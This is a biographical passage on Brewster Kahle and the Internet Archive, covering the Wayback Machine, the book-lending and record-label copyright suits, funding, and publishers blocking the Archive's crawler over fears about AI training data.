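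Kahle told Hopper, "We're jazzed that they closed the investigation without doing anything." In E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Clears Amazon Subsidiary in Privacy Case*, he said he believed the policy had reflected the company's practices and that "no personally identifiable user information has ever been used for any purpose".

Kahle's reply did not address the complaint that Alexa had collected the information after promising anonymity. He may have been right that Alexa never used it, and none of these reports describes a case in which it did. His claim about the policy is hard to accept, since Alexa had to change the policy. Smith told Hopper that the company should instead have changed the software to work as the original policy had promised.

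Alexa later became best known for ranking websites by their traffic. Amazon closed it on 1 May 2022.

### The Wayback Machine

For its first five years the Archive had a large collection that the public could not easily browse. Kahle opened the collection to the public on 24 October 2001, at a library of the University of California at Berkeley, with a free service called the Wayback Machine, named after a time machine in the *Rocky and Bullwinkle* cartoons. A user enters the address of a Web page, chooses a date from a list of saved copies and sees the page roughly as it was. Unlike the 404 Killer, the service worked without Alexa's toolbar and could show old versions of pages that were still online.

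Cybercultural's *2001* (2025) describes the demonstration, which took place six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Kahle chose to show a White House page from September 1996 on which President Clinton made preventing hijackings and terrorist attacks in the air a priority.

Kurt Bollacker, the Archive's technical director, led the work on the Wayback Machine. According to the Library of Congress notice, Alexa created the technology, but the two organizations appear to have built it together. A Web page is usually made up of many files, and Kahle said that finding all the images, videos and scripts that belonged to each page was "tricky" and required special software.

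The service also made the gaps in the collection visible. Kahle told EFF that the plan had been to copy every page of every website every two months, and that "you could do that". Cybercultural found that the collection fell short of that for some prominent sites. CNN's website opened in 1995, but the Wayback Machine has no copies from before the middle of 2000. The BBC's first saved page dates from December 1996, but its record has large gaps until early 2000. The musician David Bowie's site, BowieNet, opened in September 1998, but the first copy is from November 1999.

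Many people expected the Wayback Machine to lead to lawsuits because it publicly displayed copies of other people's work without permission. In Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Ian Milligan*, the historian Ian Milligan recalls a "universal opinion" in 2001 that the service was a good idea and that its owners would be sued.

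## Leading the Internet Archive: lawsuits, public positions and honors since 2001

As people had expected in 2001, the Internet Archive was sued, but the two largest lawsuits concerned books and music, not saved web pages. By then it had grown into a general library. Kahle still runs it, with the title of digital librarian.

The Archive celebrated its trillionth saved web page in October 2025. Edwards (2026), who manages its infrastructure, reports that the Archive captures 800 million pages a day. At that rate, the next trillion would take less than three and a half years. The Archive has digitized 8.4 million books in 22 scanning centers and holds 13 million audio items and 1.3 million pieces of software. The Computer History Museum puts the collection at more than 145 petabytes, about 3,600 times the size of the web collection in 2001.

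Some of the servers stand in the Archive's headquarters, a former Christian Science church in San Francisco. Hew-Low (2026) writes in *My Journey Through San Francisco’s Internet Archive* that the Archive chose the building because its columns resemble those of the Library of Alexandria. The main hall holds a three-foot terracotta statue of each employee who has worked there for at least three years, according to Gazetteer SF's *Brewster Kahle’s Memory Palace*.

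Kahle told Mooney that the Archive aims to raise about $30 million a year. Libraries and museums provide a third by paying it to collect web pages and digitize books. Large foundations and individual donors give another third. The rest comes from about 200,000 people whose donations, he said, average $10. But 200,000 gifts of $10 make only $2 million. To reach $10 million, each person would have to give about $50 a year, so either many of them give several times or the average is higher than he said.

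The library fees have made the Archive less dependent on any one partner than it was in 2001, when Alexa supplied its new pages. More than 1,300 institutions in 40 countries now use Archive-It, the Archive's service for building web collections. The Archive's software also tests the links in Wikipedia articles and replaces dead ones with links to saved copies. Kahle said it had fixed 26 million links this way and was fixing about 10,000 more a day.

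### Sister libraries

Libraries named after the Internet Archive now operate in Europe (since 2004), Canada (2006) and Switzerland. When Mooney called them branches, Kahle corrected him: "Not branches. We’re separate libraries." Each operates under its own country's law. Kahle pointed out that people remember the Library of Alexandria mainly because it no longer exists. He wants the libraries to exchange copies of their collections, so that if a government cut off its part of the Internet, or someone destroyed one of the libraries, the others would still have the record.

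Kahle said that churches and kings used to destroy libraries, but that corporations now lead the destruction, with governments working for them. The Canadian library keeps some of its servers in Vancouver and some at the University of Victoria. He would tell Mooney only that the third site was a small place in British Columbia.

In May, the Internet Archive announced the Swiss foundation, based in St. Gallen (Internet Archive, 2026). It will first focus on endangered archives from around the world and on AI. Damian Borth, a computer scientist at the University of St. Gallen, leads a joint project to archive AI models, which few libraries have tried. heise online's *Humanity's Memory* reported the launch but noted that resistance to the Archive's work was growing.

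Separate organizations protect against a disaster or a hostile government in one country, but they are still subject to copyright law. Canada extended its copyright term from 50 to 70 years after the author's death under a treaty the United States had pushed for, so almost nothing new will enter the public domain there for two decades.

### The national security letter

In November 2007 the FBI sent the Archive a national security letter, which demands records about a user without a judge's approval. The letter also barred Kahle from discussing it with almost anyone except his lawyers. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union sued on the Archive's behalf, arguing that the gag violated the right to free speech and that the law did not allow the FBI to make such a demand of a library. The FBI said it needed the information for an authorized national security investigation.

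The FBI withdrew the letter in 2008, and a settlement allowed Kahle to talk about most of the case. Because the two sides settled, no court ruled on his constitutional argument. EFF's website describes the suit as concerning an "NSA letter", but the letter came from the FBI, not the National Security Agency.

### Lending scanned books

The publishers' lawsuit did much more damage to the library. It concerned controlled digital lending, in which a library lends scans of printed books and never lends more copies at once than it owns. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2024), in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, describes how the Archive did this from 2011. A partner non-profit bought printed books or accepted them as gifts, mostly from a used-book seller, and sent them to the Archive for scanning. The printed copies then went into shipping containers. A reader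 with a free account could borrow up to ten scans for up to fourteen days each, and software was supposed to prevent copying.

In 2018 the Archive began to count other libraries' books as well. Each library sent a list of the printed books it did not lend out, and for each title the Archive had already scanned, one more reader could borrow the scan. By December 2021, 62 libraries were taking part, and readers were borrowing about 70,000 books a day.

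The Archive dropped the limit on 24 March 2020, after the pandemic had closed schools and libraries. Its National Emergency Library let up to 10,000 people borrow the same book at once. Hachette, HarperCollins, Penguin Random House and Wiley sued on 1 June, and the Archive restored the limit two weeks later. According to Publishers Weekly's *Internet Archive Copyright Case Ends Without Supreme Court Review* (2024), publishers had disliked the Archive's lending for years, but a lawsuit had not looked imminent before the emergency program. That program probably prompted the suit. But the publishers also challenged the ordinary lending, and the outcome of the appeal depended on it.

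The Archive relied on fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In *Let Readers Read*, Freeland (2024) wrote that the Archive wanted its patrons to be able to borrow the books it owned, as they would at any other library. The publishers argued that a scan is a new copy, and that libraries could already license e-books from them.

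Judge John Koeltl ruled for the publishers on all four points in March 2023. The appeals court upheld the result in September 2024, although it found, unlike Koeltl, that the Archive's lending was not commercial. But the Archive had copied whole books for the same purpose as the originals, and it had advertised the scans to libraries with the line "You Don’t Have to Buy it Again!" The judges took this as evidence that the scans were meant to replace the publishers' books.

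The two sides argued hardest over whether the lending had cost the publishers anything. Rasmus Jørgensen, an expert for the Archive, compared e-book loans before and after the emergency library closed. He reasoned that if readers had been using it in place of licensed e-books, library e-book loans should have risen when it closed. Instead, those loans fell, and Hachette's sales of the books in the suit fell by 21 percent in print and 29 percent as e-books. The court gave this little weight because the closure came in June 2020, when the pandemic surge in e-book reading was fading anyway.

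The publishers offered no sales analysis, and the court said they did not need one, because a defendant who claims fair use has to show that the copying does not harm the market. The court considered it "self-evident" that widespread free lending would hurt sales, and it also counted unpaid license fees as a loss. Nobody established how many sales the lending had displaced.

Authors also objected to the lending. The novelist Sandra Cisneros told the court that finding scans of her books on the site was like seeing her stolen possessions in a pawn shop. The judges accepted that e-book fees might burden libraries but held that Congress had already balanced that burden against authors' right to payment.

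The Archive decided not to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Internet Archive (2024) said it would continue to honor an agreement with the Association of American Publishers to remove books at member publishers' request. The Archive also paid the publishers an undisclosed sum, which the association said would cover a substantial part of their legal costs.

Readers lost access to more than 500,000 books. The suit named only 127, and the four publishers had about 33,000 in the collection, according to Publishers Weekly, so most of the removals probably resulted from the wider agreement with the association.

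### The old records and the credit union

In August 2023, five months after Koeltl's ruling, Universal, Sony and other record companies filed the second copyright suit. They sued over the Great 78 Project, which had digitized some 400,000 78 rpm discs and put the recordings online for anyone to hear. The Archive regarded this as preservation, since the discs are fragile. The companies called it "wholesale theft of generations of music" in their complaint, quoted in PC Gamer's *Internet Archive settles two-year lawsuit with record labels over music preservation program*.

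The parties told the court on 15 September 2025 that they had settled (Bloomberg Law, *Sony, Universal Music Settle Internet Archive Copyright Suit*, 2025). The terms are confidential, so it is not publicly known whether either side won (Music Business Worldwide, *Labels settle copyright lawsuit against Internet Archive*). Edwards lists 187,000 such recordings in the collection, fewer than half the number digitized. The Archive may have removed some under the settlement, or the two figures may have been counted differently.

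In 2012 Kahle co-founded the Internet Archive Federal Credit Union in New Jersey. It went into liquidation in 2015 after regulatory violations.

### Owning books and decentralizing the web

Kahle's stated goal is "universal access to all knowledge". His reason, he told Mooney, is that people who want to think critically have to be able to compare one document with another, and they cannot do that if the publisher can alter or withdraw the only copy. "You shouldn't trust a publisher to do a librarian's job," he said. His main example is the US government, which he calls the largest publisher in the world. Tens of thousands of federal web pages disappeared or changed substantially after Donald Trump's second term began, but the old versions remain in the Wayback Machine.

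Kahle opposes licensed e-books for the same reason. A library can lend a printed book it has bought until the book falls apart, but it may have to pay again for a HarperCollins e-book after 26 loans, and a Hachette license lasts two years. In his conference keynote *Library Resilience Exercises by the Internet Archive*, Kahle ranked this "license-only world" as probably a greater structural threat to libraries than book bans, budget cuts or cyberattacks. In *Libraries at Risk*, a 2025 EDUCAUSE interview, he also objected to libraries relying on outside companies to store and lend their collections.

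Kahle wants libraries to be able to buy digital books and keep them. The Archive had asked the publishers to sell it e-books permanently, and they refused. The appeals court considered the refusal irrelevant, since failing to get a deal does not give anyone the right to copy. That is sound as law, but it does not answer Kahle's complaint that a library willing to pay still cannot own the book. The publishers' best reply is that the license market works. More than 93 percent of US public libraries lend e-books, and loans rose sharply between 2010 and 2020.

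Kahle argues that libraries need legal protection to collect websites without asking permission first. He told Mooney that the Swiss national library has spent 25 years requesting permission from website owners and has about 15,000 of the five million sites it thinks it should have, or 0.3 percent. Readers can see them only at one terminal in Bern.

In a talk in Berlin in February, Kahle (2026) called archiving "a kludge", a makeshift repair that cannot fix the web. He said a web page lasts 100 days on average, that too few companies control the web, and that they watch its users. He promotes a decentralized web, in which many computers would hold copies of a page so that no single company could make it disappear. Its supporters meet at DWeb Camp, which he helped start after visiting a hackers' camp in Germany.

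### AI and "a game with many winners"

Kahle, who studied artificial intelligence at MIT, remains enthusiastic about it. "We're way into AI," he told Mooney. He wants to use AI to let researchers query material that libraries have digitized but few people read, such as river surveys and decades of fish studies.

He objects to a few companies controlling the technology. "What we want is a game with many winners," he said. He would like some 300 institutions in Canada to work on their own collections with the newest tools, but fears that they will do nothing and end up depending on large American or Chinese companies. He argued this more broadly in October 2025 on a panel with Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's designers. The Internet Archive's *Internet Luminaries Unite to Defend the Open Web* (2025) reports that the panelists blamed the web's decline on centralization, copyright and a lack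 of competition.

Public AI, which libraries and similar bodies build and run for public purposes, would be one way to get many winners. At a workshop held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technology, Kahle proposed a public AI research lab. It would bring researchers together with research libraries and pool the libraries' data to work on significant problems.

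Kahle's plan is difficult because much of what libraries hold is under copyright. He told Mooney that new companies should be able to use such collections "still under copyright rules", but the book case shows how narrowly courts can read those rules when a library copies whole works. In the Charleston Conference's *Brewster Kahle Interview* (March 2026), he also called for fair pay for creators. His plan would need a way to pay them, or a court ruling that training AI on their work is fair use.

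He returned to the subject on 15 September 2026 in a conversation with Stephen Wyber of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA). They discussed how libraries could use AI while remaining the keepers of their collections, according to Future Knowledge's *The Internet Archive at 30*.

### News publishers block the crawler

The Archive has also lost some of its access to the news because of concerns about AI. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab reported that *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and USA Today Co. were limiting what the Archive could collect or show. The publishers feared that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive as training data. Blocking AI crawlers from a newspaper's own site does little to protect its articles if the companies can copy them from the Archive.

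By May, more than 340 local news sites in the United States had done the same, according to a Nieman Lab count quoted in Techdirt's *internet archive*. Five of the country's seven largest local newspaper companies own many of these sites, so a few corporate decisions probably explain much of the increase.

Mark Graham, director of the Wayback Machine, replied for the Archive in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He later described the Archive as "collateral damage" in a fight between AI companies and publishers. In Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick called the blocking an overreaction to "a problem that probably isn’t really a problem". The same discussion includes an account of journalists who found their own outlet's material in the Wayback Machine after failing to find it in the outlet's archives.

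Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares the publishers to a newspaper that forbids libraries to keep copies. The comparison is fair about the loss to historians but less fair about the risk to publishers, since a website is much easier to copy in bulk than a bound newspaper. Neither side has published a good measure of how much AI training data comes from the Archive, so the dispute is hard to judge.

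### Honors and board seats

The National Academy of Engineering elected Kahle in 2010 for archiving all forms of digital information and making them available. In 2012 the Internet Hall of Fame included him in its first group of inductees, honoring him as a "global connector" for founding the Archive. The Computer History Museum made him a Fellow in April 2026 and credits him in its profile with a digital library of books, web pages, music, television and software that is "accessible to all".

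Kahle has left EFF's board, although some biographies still list him as a member. The Foresight Institute's biography does, but it must be many years old, because it gives the size of the Wayback Machine as 85 billion pages.
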